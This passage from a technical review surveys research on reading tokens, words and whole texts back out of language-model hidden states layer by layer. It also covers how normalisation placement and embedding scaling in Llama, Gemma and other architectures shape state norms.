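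When the training text and the target text came from the same collection, token accuracy exceeded 90% at every layer tested in Phi-3.5, Llama 3.2 1B, GPT-2 and BERT. In a 36-layer GPT-2, accuracy on Wikipedia text was 99.7% after layer 1, 99.1% after layer 19 and 94.1% after layer 36. (The paper numbers each state by the layer that receives it, so its "layer 2" is the state after layer 1.) If errors are independent, a 20-token text would be entirely correct 94% of the time after layer 1 but 30% after layer 36.

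A classifier can't name a token that it never saw in training. At layer 32 of GPT-2, one trained on Wikipedia got 98% of tokens right on similar text but 61% on a set of questions, about a quarter of whose tokens were missing from its training data. Luo and colleagues filled such gaps by placing the missing tokens in random sequences and running those through the model. They then tested the classifier on prompts containing personal details such as names and dates:

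| Model | Layers | After layer 1 | Near mid-depth | After last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 32 | 97.4% | 84.4% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 92.1% | 89.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-2 | 36 | 92.6% | 91.4% | 83.9% |
| BERT | 24 | 98.3% | 95.8% | 86.0% |

Accuracy falls with depth in all four models. The paper's headline accuracy for this method is over 90%, but none of the models reaches that at the last layer on these prompts.

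Luo and colleagues explain the decline by how the states cluster. They changed one word in a sentence from "dog" to "cat" and compared the states after layer 1 in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. The states at that word differed far more than the states after it, although the later ones all had a different prefix. They therefore write the state at position $i$ as

$$h_i = g(t_i) + \varepsilon(t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),$$

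where $g(t_i)$ depends on the current token and $\varepsilon$ is a much smaller shift caused by the preceding ones. In early layers, the states of each token form a compact cluster, well separated from the others. In later layers the clusters spread out and overlap. BERT's clusters spread less, which the team attributes to its training on filling in masked words.

The evidence for the overlap comes from charts that reduce each state to two dimensions, and clusters that overlap in two dimensions may be separate in the others. Luo and colleagues say this is why their classifier still works at the last layer. They also expect it to work on much deeper models because they saw clusters in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, but they report no accuracy for that model.

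Another of their experiments measured the clusters in all dimensions. They collected only eight examples of each token, from random token sequences, and labeled each new state with the token whose examples were closest on average. They then trained a classifier on the examples and the new states with the most confident labels. The table compares the results for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text with those of the classifier trained on plenty of real text.

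| After layer | Nearest examples | With added classifier | Classifier, full training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.6% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 85.4% | 85.5% | – |
| 19 | 60.9% | 68.7% | 99.1% |
| 28 | 24.6% | 51.7% | – |
| 36 | 4.0% | 16.5% | 94.1% |

Distance alone is nearly enough to identify the token after layer 1 but almost never enough after layer 36, where a well-trained classifier still identifies 94% of tokens correctly. The state therefore still contains the token's identity, but that identity no longer determines which states are close together, as expected if neighbours increasingly share context and meaning instead.

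The third column shows that a flexible classifier doesn't help much without good examples. Luo and colleagues found that random sequences produce realistic states in early layers but not in late ones, so eight examples from real text might do better at layer 36. Some of the failures in the second column may be states that the method left unlabelled because its confidence was too low.

A known drawback of flexible classifiers is that they can learn arbitrary labels. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compared linear and multilayer probes for word identity and found the linear ones more selective, meaning that their accuracy on real labels exceeded their accuracy on arbitrary ones by a wider margin. Selectivity matters more for studying how a model organises words than for recovering a text, which only requires correct answers on new states. Luo and colleagues measured accuracy on text the classifier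 hadn't seen.

### Tokens that seem to disappear

In an earlier study, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found that some tokens become unreadable after only a few layers. They trained separate linear probes at every layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each, to identify the current token, each of the three tokens before it, and the next one. On ordinary text in Llama 2, accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell gradually with depth, while accuracy for the next token rose.

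The drop was much steeper at the last token of a multi-token name. In "Star Wars", for example, the probes soon could not recover either "Star" or "Wars" from the state at "Wars". The same happened at the last token of words that the tokenizer splits, such as "northeastern", which is four tokens in Llama 2. The drop was milder at the first and middle tokens of names, and other tokens showed no such drop. Feucht and colleagues call the effect erasure, and suggest that early layers replace the separate tokens with a representation of the whole name or word.

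If the probes had seen too few names in training, accuracy on the first and middle tokens should have fallen as well. The team also found that the word sequences in names were about as common in the training data as other sequences. However, a shortage of examples could explain part of the gradual decline on ordinary text. The probes learned from 428,000 tokens, an average of 13 per vocabulary item in Llama 2 and only about 3 in Llama 3. In GPT-2, Luo and colleagues got poor results with fewer than ten examples per token, especially in later layers, though their classifier was larger and probably needed more data than a linear probe.

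Erasure also varies between individual names. Feucht and colleagues used an erasure score to pick out multi-token words and names from 500 Wikipedia articles. Only 44.9% of the sequences it found in Llama 2 were multi-token words or names, and only 5% in Llama 3. In both models, it missed over 98% of the multi-token words and names in the articles. Erasure is therefore clear when averaged over many names, but it can't reliably detect a particular one.

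"Erasure" is misleading if it suggests that the current token can no longer be recovered. Matching recovered nearly every web-page prompt from layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B, and web pages contain many names and words that span several tokens. Given the prefix, the states at the ends of those names still identified the right token. The probes could no longer use a direction that marks "Wars" the same way in every context, which matching doesn't need.

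*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence from linear probes for the current token. Probe accuracy was highest in the earliest layers and lowest around mid-depth, then partly recovered before declining again near the end. Earlier positions can't see the current token, so later layers can only get information about it from the middle-layer state at its own position, apart from what is easy to guess from the prefix. Unless such guesses explain the entire recovery, the middle-layer probes missed information that was there.

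### Split words that become readable as wholes

If the model replaces separate tokens with a whole word, we should be able to recover that word from its hidden states. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split words that have their own token, such as "cats", into pieces such as "ca" and "ts". They gave the model these pieces after 100 tokens of the original text, then compared the hidden state at the last piece with the rows of the embedding table.

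In Llama 2 7B, the whole word was often the best match from layer 8 onwards. The success rate peaked at over 80% at layer 15, then fell. The match was right in at least one layer for 93.2% of the words. When the words were misspelled instead of split, the peak was only about 40%. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B showed a similar trend.

This result does not necessarily contradict an earlier study of small changes to tokens, because the two studies define success differently. The earlier study found that states were hard to match with their input embeddings from layer 8 onwards. If the state at "ts" is closest to the embedding of "cats", Kaplan and colleagues count a success, but it would be an error for a method that looks for the input token. The state at "ts" can match "cats" only after attention has brought in "ca", so their test already measures recovery of a short stretch of the prefix.

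Further measurements suggest how the model assembles the word. In layers 1 and 2, the last token of a multi-token word attended more to the tokens before it than a single-token word did, and in the following layers it attended less. For 85% of words, an MLP update pointed to the whole word before the hidden state did.

Words that the tokenizer itself splits into several tokens have no row of their own in the embedding table, so Kaplan and colleagues inserted the state at the word's last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. Llama 2 7B repeated 64% of the words correctly when the state came from layers 5 to 7, and failed on 22.6% whichever layer it came from. They suggest that the model may have no stored form for those 22.6%. It's also possible that the model has one but can't use a middle-layer state as input.

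Newer models also rebuild words from characters. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B text with every word split into characters. Depending on the model and dataset, between 51% and 97% of the original word tokens appeared in predictions read from the hidden states. This is a looser test than Kaplan's, because a word counted if it was anywhere among the top few candidates.

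### Recovering a whole text from one state

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) set a much harder task. Its verbaliser had to reconstruct a text of up to 64 tokens from only the hidden state at the last token. A second model then used only the reconstruction to answer one question about the text's gist and one about a detail. A judge compared the answers with the original text and scored them from 0 to 1.

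They took states from layers 3, 9, 15, 21, 27 and 31 of the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. Reconstructions from the early layers were much worse than those from the middle and late layers, for both gist and detail. The pattern was the same in Mistral Small 24B, and when a smaller model from another family did the decoding. At layer 31 of Llama, the best version of the verbaliser built from Llama scored 0.59 for gist and 0.62 for detail.

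The best layer depended on the kind of text. For emotional texts, such as film reviews and tweets, scores were high by the middle layers and then levelled off. Scores for news and scientific texts improved most with depth, while Wikipedia articles were hard at every layer. Zhao and colleagues infer that a text's general mood is readable early, whereas specific facts become readable only in later layers.

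*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) found a weaker version of the same trend in Qwen3 4B (36 layers). Its verbaliser could learn from every layer tested between 3 and 33, but it did slightly and consistently better with middle to late layers and scored best at layer 27.

### Why the rankings are reversed

Before the first layer, the vector at the last position of a 64-token text reflects only the last token. A reader can identify that token every time, but a verbaliser that has to reproduce the whole text must guess the other 63.

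From layer 1 onwards, the hidden state depends on the whole text, but the traces of earlier tokens may at first be too small or tangled for a decoder to use. Later layers can make these traces easier to read, while the current token becomes harder to read as its embedding makes up less of the state.

The rule that a deeper layer can't reveal more than a shallower one holds only if the observer has the states at every position. An observer who has the state at only one position can't compute the state after layer 4 from the state after layer 3, because attention also needs the states at earlier positions. A deeper layer's state can therefore contain usable information about the prefix that a shallower layer's state at the same position lacks.

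The targets of the four main studies fit this account:

| Study | State used | What the reader must recover | Easiest layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Each position's own | Current token | Early |
| Feucht and colleagues | Each position's own | Current or nearby token | Early |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Last piece of a word | Whole word | Middle |
| Zhao and colleagues | Last position of a text | Gist and one detail | Middle and late |

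In general, the more of the prefix the target includes, the deeper the layers that work best. Feucht's probes for preceding tokens are an exception, because those tokens also became harder to read with depth even though they are part of the prefix. The content of the earlier text thus seems to become more readable in late states, but not its exact words.

Zhao's tests on summaries of patients' notes are consistent with this. The verbalisers, most of them reading late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, scored between 0.38 and 0.52 on the patient's main complaint, but none gave the right name in more than 9% of cases.

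The comparison is indirect because the studies used different models, texts and decoding methods. A cleaner test would train one kind of decoder at every layer to recover both the last token and the gist. In the closest test, Luo and colleagues compared two targets in Phi-3.5 on the same text. With their method for small training sets, accuracy for the current token fell from 95.4% after layer 1 to 39.3% after layer 32. When they applied the model's own output weights to the hidden states, accuracy for the next token rose from 0.7% to 44.3%.

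Late states don't preserve everything in a form that a decoder can use. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied a verbaliser trained on layer 24 states to models that had each learned to keep a particular word secret. For six of these models, the verbaliser revealed the secret word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24. It also named concepts added to the residual stream at layer 12 more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24.

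### When a reader fails

Poor token recovery is often due to the method used to read the hidden states. In the Phi-3.5 test, the output weights identified the current token at most 0.7% of the time at any layer, while the other method was over 95% accurate after layer 1. The output weights were trained to predict the next token, so their low accuracy doesn't show whether the hidden states contained the current one.

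The same applies to verbalisers. Zhao and colleagues first trained a verbaliser to reproduce the source text, then trained it further on pairs of its own reconstructions, rewarding the better one in each pair. The further training raised its combined score for gist and detail at layer 31 from 0.46 to 0.61, although the states hadn't changed. They acknowledge that a failed reconstruction may reflect the limits of the decoder. Their low scores for early layers could therefore understate what those states contain, though several differently trained verbalisers also scored poorly on those layers.

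A probe and a trained decoder can also extract different information from the same states. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a decoder by Chalnev whose written explanations were specific enough to identify the right state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same states more accurately.

A verbaliser's answers need checking even when they are fluent. *Rep2Text* (2025), an earlier method for decoding a text from its last state, collapsed in a control that paired states with unrelated texts, so the decoder wasn't relying only on its knowledge of language. But that control can't show which details of a particular answer come from the state. In Zhao's patient summaries, three verbalisers trained to answer questions directly gave a wrong or made-up name in 87% to 99% of cases. Zhao's own verbaliser did so in 10%, mostly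 because it left the name out instead.

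## Why model families differ

Thomas and colleagues tuned matching thresholds that were several times larger for Gemma 2 than for Llama 3.1, and the two models differ in almost every design choice. Some of these choices change the size of the hidden states, some change the spacing between candidate tokens, and at least one makes no difference for short prompts. Size and spacing affect matching under noise, the second meaning of "invertible". The training experiments discussed below measured hidden states, not token recovery, so any link to recovery is an inference.

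### Llama and Gemma side by side

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 26 | 48 |
| Coordinates per state | 4,096 | 2,304 | 3,840 |
| Vocabulary | 128,256 | 256,000 | 262,144 |
| Output weights | Separate table | Same table as the embeddings | Same table as the embeddings |
| Factor applied to embeddings | 1 | 48 | 62 |
| Gain in RMSNorm | $\gamma$ | $1+\gamma$ | $1+\gamma$ |
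| Output normalisation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attention reaches | All earlier tokens | The last 4,096 tokens and all earlier ones, in alternate layers | The last 1,024 tokens in five layers out of six, all earlier ones in the sixth |

Gemma models differ in design. Srivastava and Kanan classify the original Gemma 7B as a plain pre-norm model, like Llama, and Gemma 2 9B as one that normalises both the input and the output of each sublayer. A result for Gemma 7B, such as its shrinking norms at ordinary positions, is therefore weak evidence about Gemma 2.

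Several of these differences have simple effects. Width mostly rescales norms and distances together, which leaves the relative gap unchanged.

A larger vocabulary can shrink the gap but never widen it, because it adds pairs of candidates. Gemma 2's tokens form 32.8 billion pairs and Llama's form 8.2 billion. But the number of pairs alone doesn't predict how much the gap shrinks, because adding a thousand well-separated tokens would leave it unchanged and adding a single near-duplicate could shrink it drastically.

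The RMSNorm gain is $1+\gamma$ in Gemma and $\gamma$ in Llama, where $\gamma$ is the stored weight. This makes no difference to what a trained model can compute, since $1+\gamma$ can take any value that $\gamma$ can. It can affect training, because weight decay, if applied to $\gamma$, pulls Gemma's gain towards 1 and Llama's towards 0. It also matters when reading the weights directly, since a stored value of −0.9 in Gemma means a gain of 0.1.

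Local attention can't explain the recovery results on short prompts. Gemma 2's local layers attend to the last 4,096 tokens, which covers all of a 50- or 200-token text, so they reach as far back as the global layers. The difference could matter when recovering a very long text from its last state, because information from distant tokens has to pass through a global layer or through several local layers in turn.

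Depth has a clearer effect on the size of hidden states. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) proves that the output variance of an untrained pre-norm model rises linearly with the number of layers. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compares trained pre-norm models of the same width and finds that the variance of the last hidden state is higher in deeper models. The deeper models also had more parameters, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of depth from that of model size.

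### The embedding table and its scale

Gemma multiplies every embedding by the square root of the width before the first layer, which is $\sqrt{2304} = 48$ in Gemma 2 2B. This scales norms and distances equally, so it doesn't change cosine similarity or the relative gap at the embedding. But the next sublayer's update doesn't depend on the embedding's length, so a larger factor makes the first updates smaller relative to the embedding and leaves more of it in the hidden state.

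Suppose two candidate tokens have embeddings of length 1 that lie 0.5 apart, and the first layer adds the same perpendicular vector of length 10 to both.

| After the first layer | No scaling | Embeddings × 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | 10.05 | 49.0 |
| Cosine between state and embedding | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Distance between candidates | 0.5 | 24 |
| Relative gap | 5% | 49% |

In this example, scaling makes the current token much easier to identify, both by matching under rounding error and by finding the nearest embedding. Later updates would gradually reduce this advantage.

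Training could cancel the factor of 48 by making the embeddings 48 times shorter. Gemma's shared table makes this less likely, because the same rows also produce the next-token scores. With gains of 1, the final normalisation gives the last state a length of 48, so a row of length 1 can produce a score of up to 48. If every row had length 1/48, all scores would lie between −1 and 1, and none of the 256,000 tokens could get a probability above about 0.003%. The final gains would have to grow to compensate. Llama 3.1 8B has separate input and output tables, so its input embeddings can take any length without affecting the scores.

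### How output normalisation limits the norm

In a model with output normalisation, the last step before each addition to the residual stream is an RMSNorm. If sublayer $k$ computes the vector $v$, its update is

$$u_{k,i} = g_{k,i}\,\frac{v_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(v)}.$$

Before the gains apply, the vector has length $\sqrt d$. If $G_k$ is the largest gain in absolute value, the update therefore can't be longer than $G_k\sqrt d$. Each layer makes two updates, and the length of a sum can't exceed the sum of the lengths, so after $L$ layers

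$$\lVert h_L\rVert \le \lVert h_0\rVert + \sqrt d\,\sum_{k=1}^{2L} G_k.$$

In a model with the shape of Gemma 2 2B, a starting norm of 48 and all gains equal to 1, each of the 52 updates has length 48. The final norm is therefore at most $48 + 52\times 48 = 2{,}544$, which it reaches only if every update points in the same direction as the state. If every update is perpendicular to the state, the final norm is $48\sqrt{53}$, or about 349.

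The two cases explain why authors describe the growth differently. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) assume that each update adds a nearly constant amount to the variance, so the variance grows linearly with depth and the norm grows as its square root. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* allows for aligned updates and so proves a looser limit, in which the mean absolute coordinate grows at most linearly and the variance at most quadratically.

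The limit is linear in depth only if the largest gain stays fixed, and the gains can grow under the theorem's assumptions. For example, with lengths measured in units of $\sqrt d$, a state of length 1 that receives four aligned updates with gains of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grows to lengths of 2, 4, 8 and 16. This growth is exponential, yet the length never exceeds the starting length plus the sum of the update lengths.

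Srivastava and Kanan found that the gains on MLP outputs grow almost steadily with depth in Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B, which both use output normalisation. The gains on attention outputs show a much weaker pattern. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, argue that output gains can speed up norm growth because developers usually exempt them from weight decay.

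The hidden state's norm also has a finite limit in a pre-norm model. Each sublayer's normalised inputs lie in a bounded region, so with fixed weights its output is bounded, and the norm is at most the starting norm plus the sum of the sublayers' limits. Multiplying a sublayer's last matrix by 100 makes its update 100 times as long, whereas with output normalisation the update would stay the same because its limit depends only on the gains.

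### What else output normalisation changes

Output normalisation also prevents a sublayer from giving a few tokens much longer updates than the rest. No update can be longer than $G_k\sqrt d$, and if the gains are equal, every token's update has the same length. Otherwise, the length depends on which of the update's coordinates are largest.

Output normalisation makes massive activations harder to create in one step. A sublayer can add at most $\sqrt d$ times a coordinate's gain to that coordinate, where $d$ is the model's width, and it reaches this limit only if its output is zero everywhere else. In Llama 2 7B, $\sqrt d$ is 64, and one MLP adds about 2,622 to its largest outlier coordinate. With output normalisation, an update that large would need a gain of at least 41. A model could still learn such a gain, or build up the outlier over many layers.

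This could widen or narrow the gap. Suppose a sublayer's outputs for two candidates are (3, 4) and (6, 8). A pre-norm model adds them unchanged, which may increase the distance between the candidates by up to 5. Output normalisation turns both into the same update, so this sublayer adds nothing to that distance. Figliolia and Millidge mention a related drawback, which is that normalisation may discard information retrieved from earlier tokens and carried by the length of an attention output.

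Output normalisation can also magnify small errors. If a sublayer's output has length 0.1 and a rounding error of 0.001, a pre-norm model adds an error of 0.001 to the residual stream. With gains of 1 and a width of 2,304, output normalisation stretches the output to length 48 and the error to about 0.48. How much this matters depends on how often real sublayers produce such short outputs. But a smaller residual stream norm in late layers reduces the rounding error from storing the stream, so we can't tell from the design alone whether matching becomes easier.

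### Controlled training comparisons

The best evidence about architecture comes from training models on the same data and changing only the architecture. Kim and colleagues did this with models of 400 million, 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. They trained each architecture on 30 billion tokens with five random seeds and measured the hidden states on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

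One study compared three placements of normalisation in transformers. With plain pre-norm, the variance of the hidden states grew roughly linearly across the layers at the start of training, but exponentially later on. Post-norm, an older design that normalises the residual stream itself after every addition, kept the variance roughly constant. With Peri-LN, which normalises both the input and the output of each sublayer, growth stayed moderate throughout training. The trends were the same at all model sizes tested. Because all three designs had the same data and training budget, this is good evidence that the placement of normalisation affects the size of hidden states.

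Peri-LN is weaker evidence about output normalisation alone, because it also normalises the embedding before the first layer. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues left out the embedding normalisation and froze the output gains at 1. Training still had fewer sudden gradient jumps and a lower loss than plain pre-norm, although learned gains did slightly better. With frozen gains, the deeper layers contributed less to the residual stream, as expected when updates of constant length are added to a growing state. This favours learning larger gains in deeper layers.

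The paper also uses "massive activations" for large hidden states in general. Its measurements are averages and variances, so they don't show whether output normalisation removes the single-coordinate outliers that Sun, Chen and colleagues described. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed those outliers by changing the normalisation, which is more direct evidence.

Srivastava and Kanan's later comparison may conflict with Kim's result. They also trained pre-norm and Peri-LN models on the same data, and they refer to variance growth in pre-norm models "and even more so" in Peri-LN, which may mean that variance grew faster in Peri-LN models. Their reported ratios can't settle this because each ratio compares a design with a modified version of itself, not with the other design. Unlike Kim, they trained without weight decay, but this would not explain a conflict because it should have increased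 variance growth in the pre-norm models.

### Scaling the input instead

A different remedy leaves the output free and shrinks the input. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed dividing the normalised input at layer $l$ by $\sqrt l$:

$$h'_l = \frac{1}{\sqrt l}\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_l).$$

Under the proposal, each sublayer at layer 16 receives an input a quarter of the usual size. A Llama-type MLP is approximately quadratic for small inputs, so its update shrinks to about a sixteenth of its usual size. The proposal was meant to stop the variance from exploding so that deep layers would contribute more.

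The first part seems to work, though less than the formula suggests. By Srivastava and Kanan's figures for models with 1.3 billion parameters, a pre-norm model's final variance was about 3.5 times that of one with scaled inputs, so its norm was about 1.9 times as large. They also found that the learned gains largely undo the fixed scaling.

A smaller norm doesn't guarantee that later layers change the state more. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth* (2025) tested the method in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters and found no discernible improvement in how much they used their later layers. Computation instead became more concentrated in earlier layers. We also shouldn't assume that a smaller norm makes the states of later layers easier or harder to invert.

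### Designs that separate length from direction

More radical designs control the norm directly. Franke and colleagues trained models with 0.5 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens. The norm of each layer's input rose with depth in the ordinary GPT but not in nGPT, which normalises the residual stream after every update. Their own design, which replaces most exact normalisations with fixed factors, greatly reduced the growth.

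Figliolia and Millidge's norm-agnostic network stores the direction of each state separately from its length. A sublayer's output first loses the part that points along the state. The network then gives the rest a fixed length and multiplies it by a learned maximum $\alpha$ and a factor $m$ between 0 and 1, which depends on the state's direction. Since the update is perpendicular to the state, the norm grows by a factor of

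$$\sqrt{1+\alpha^2m^2}.$$

The ordinary and norm-agnostic networks had 18 to 40 layers and 900 million parameters each, of which any one token uses 150 million. At 18 layers, the ordinary model's norms were up to about 120 times larger than the norm-agnostic model's. So architecture can strongly affect the norm, but this comparison doesn't measure the effect of output normalisation alone, because the norm-agnostic design also removes aligned updates, centres the outputs, learns an overall scale for the embeddings and adds the factor $m$.

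An ordinary model normalises the last hidden state before computing its scores, so the state's norm has almost no effect on the prediction. In the norm-agnostic network, the final norm multiplies the scores and determines how confident the prediction is. A norm 120 times larger would make its predictions extremely confident, so there is direct training pressure to keep the norm small.

The study also separates norm growth from anisotropy. Figliolia and Millidge gave every state the length $\sqrt d$ and measured the total variance around the mean state $\mu$, which is then

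$$V = d - \lVert\mu\rVert^2.$$

The average cosine similarity is approximately $1 - V/d$, so it rises as the variance falls. In the norm-agnostic networks, the variance fell with depth, so the states pointed in increasingly similar directions despite their much smaller norms. The ordinary models showed no such marked trend. States can therefore be highly anisotropic without having large norms, and reducing the norm doesn't necessarily spread them out.

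The number of directions in which the hidden states varied stayed fairly stable across layers in the norm-agnostic networks but increased in the later layers of the ordinary networks. This number describes the whole set of states, so it doesn't show whether the closest candidate tokens moved together.

The norm-agnostic model with 22 layers also lacked the strong attention sink that its ordinary counterpart developed at the first token. Figliolia and Millidge suggest that an attention sublayer with nothing useful to add can set $m$ close to zero, so it doesn't need a place to put surplus attention. They also expected fewer outliers in the hidden states, but they tested for outliers in the weights instead. The largest weight in the first matrix of the MLPs fell from 20 to 14 times the typical size, which is promising but doesn't measure massive activations.

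### Comparisons of released models

Released models differ in data, size and training as well as architecture, so a difference between them is weaker evidence about architecture than it would be if nothing else varied. Similarities can still show which properties hold despite those differences.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the updates of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, Gemma, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen2, each layer tends to undo part of the previous layer's update. The cosine similarity between neighbouring updates averages about −0.2 and is as low as −0.4 for some pairs. The effect is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show it.

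These cancellations keep the norm well below the sum of the updates' lengths. Suppose 26 layers each add an update of length 1, neighbouring updates have a cosine of −0.2, and all other pairs are perpendicular. If we ignore the starting embedding, the squared norm is $26 - 2\times 0.2\times 25 = 16$, so the norm is 4. It would be 5.1 if neighbouring updates were also perpendicular, and 26 if all the updates pointed in the same direction.

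This pattern develops during training and doesn't come from the architecture alone. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent cancellation after 5% of training, but it had begun to appear by 21% and then strengthened. They suggest that GPT-2 and Phi may lack it because those models were trained with dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero. This is a guess, since the models also differ in other ways. Because Llama 3 and Gemma both have the pattern, it is more likely to explain how they differ from GPT-2 than how they differ from each other.

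Differences between model families may not all come from design. Fernando and Guitchounts found that effective rank, measured over the whole network, was about the same in Llama 3.1 8B and the 42-layer Gemma 4 E4B, but six times as high in OLMo 3 7B, which has the same number of layers as Llama. OLMo's effective rank fell about eightfold during training. Learned weights can therefore affect this property more than model family does.

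### Explaining the Gemma and Llama thresholds

The thresholds from the matching experiment are consistent with Gemma's embedding scale and output normalisation. Per coordinate, Gemma 2 2B's threshold is about 65 times Llama 3.1 8B's after the first layer, 7 times at roughly two-thirds of the depth and 4.6 times at 81%. If thresholds roughly follow the size of the states, Gemma's states start much larger than Llama's and the ratio shrinks with depth.

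Embedding scaling would produce the large initial difference. It would also make Gemma's growth look slower, because updates of a given length change a long state by a smaller percentage. Output normalisation could slow the growth further. The two models differ in both respects, so we can't tell from their thresholds how much each contributes. The factor of 65 is also uncertain, because Llama's first threshold is so small.

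Nearly every prompt was recovered from both models, so their recovery rates differ little. Even a complete explanation of the thresholds wouldn't explain that difference.

The training comparisons described here measured norms, variances, angles and prediction, but not the gap between candidate tokens or the numerical noise. The main recovery experiments, by Thomas, Nikolaou, Dong, Luo and their colleagues, used released models. Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence using pairs of models like those of Kim and colleagues. They could run the same text through each model twice, on different hardware, measure the noise at each layer, and compare it with half the gap.

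If output normalisation changes only the scale, the ratio of gap to noise should be the same with and without it. A higher ratio with normalisation in the late layers would mean that it makes tokens easier to recover, and repeating the measurement across the five seeds would show whether the difference is larger than expected by chance. Testing embedding scaling would need a separate pair of models that differ only in the factor of $\sqrt d$.
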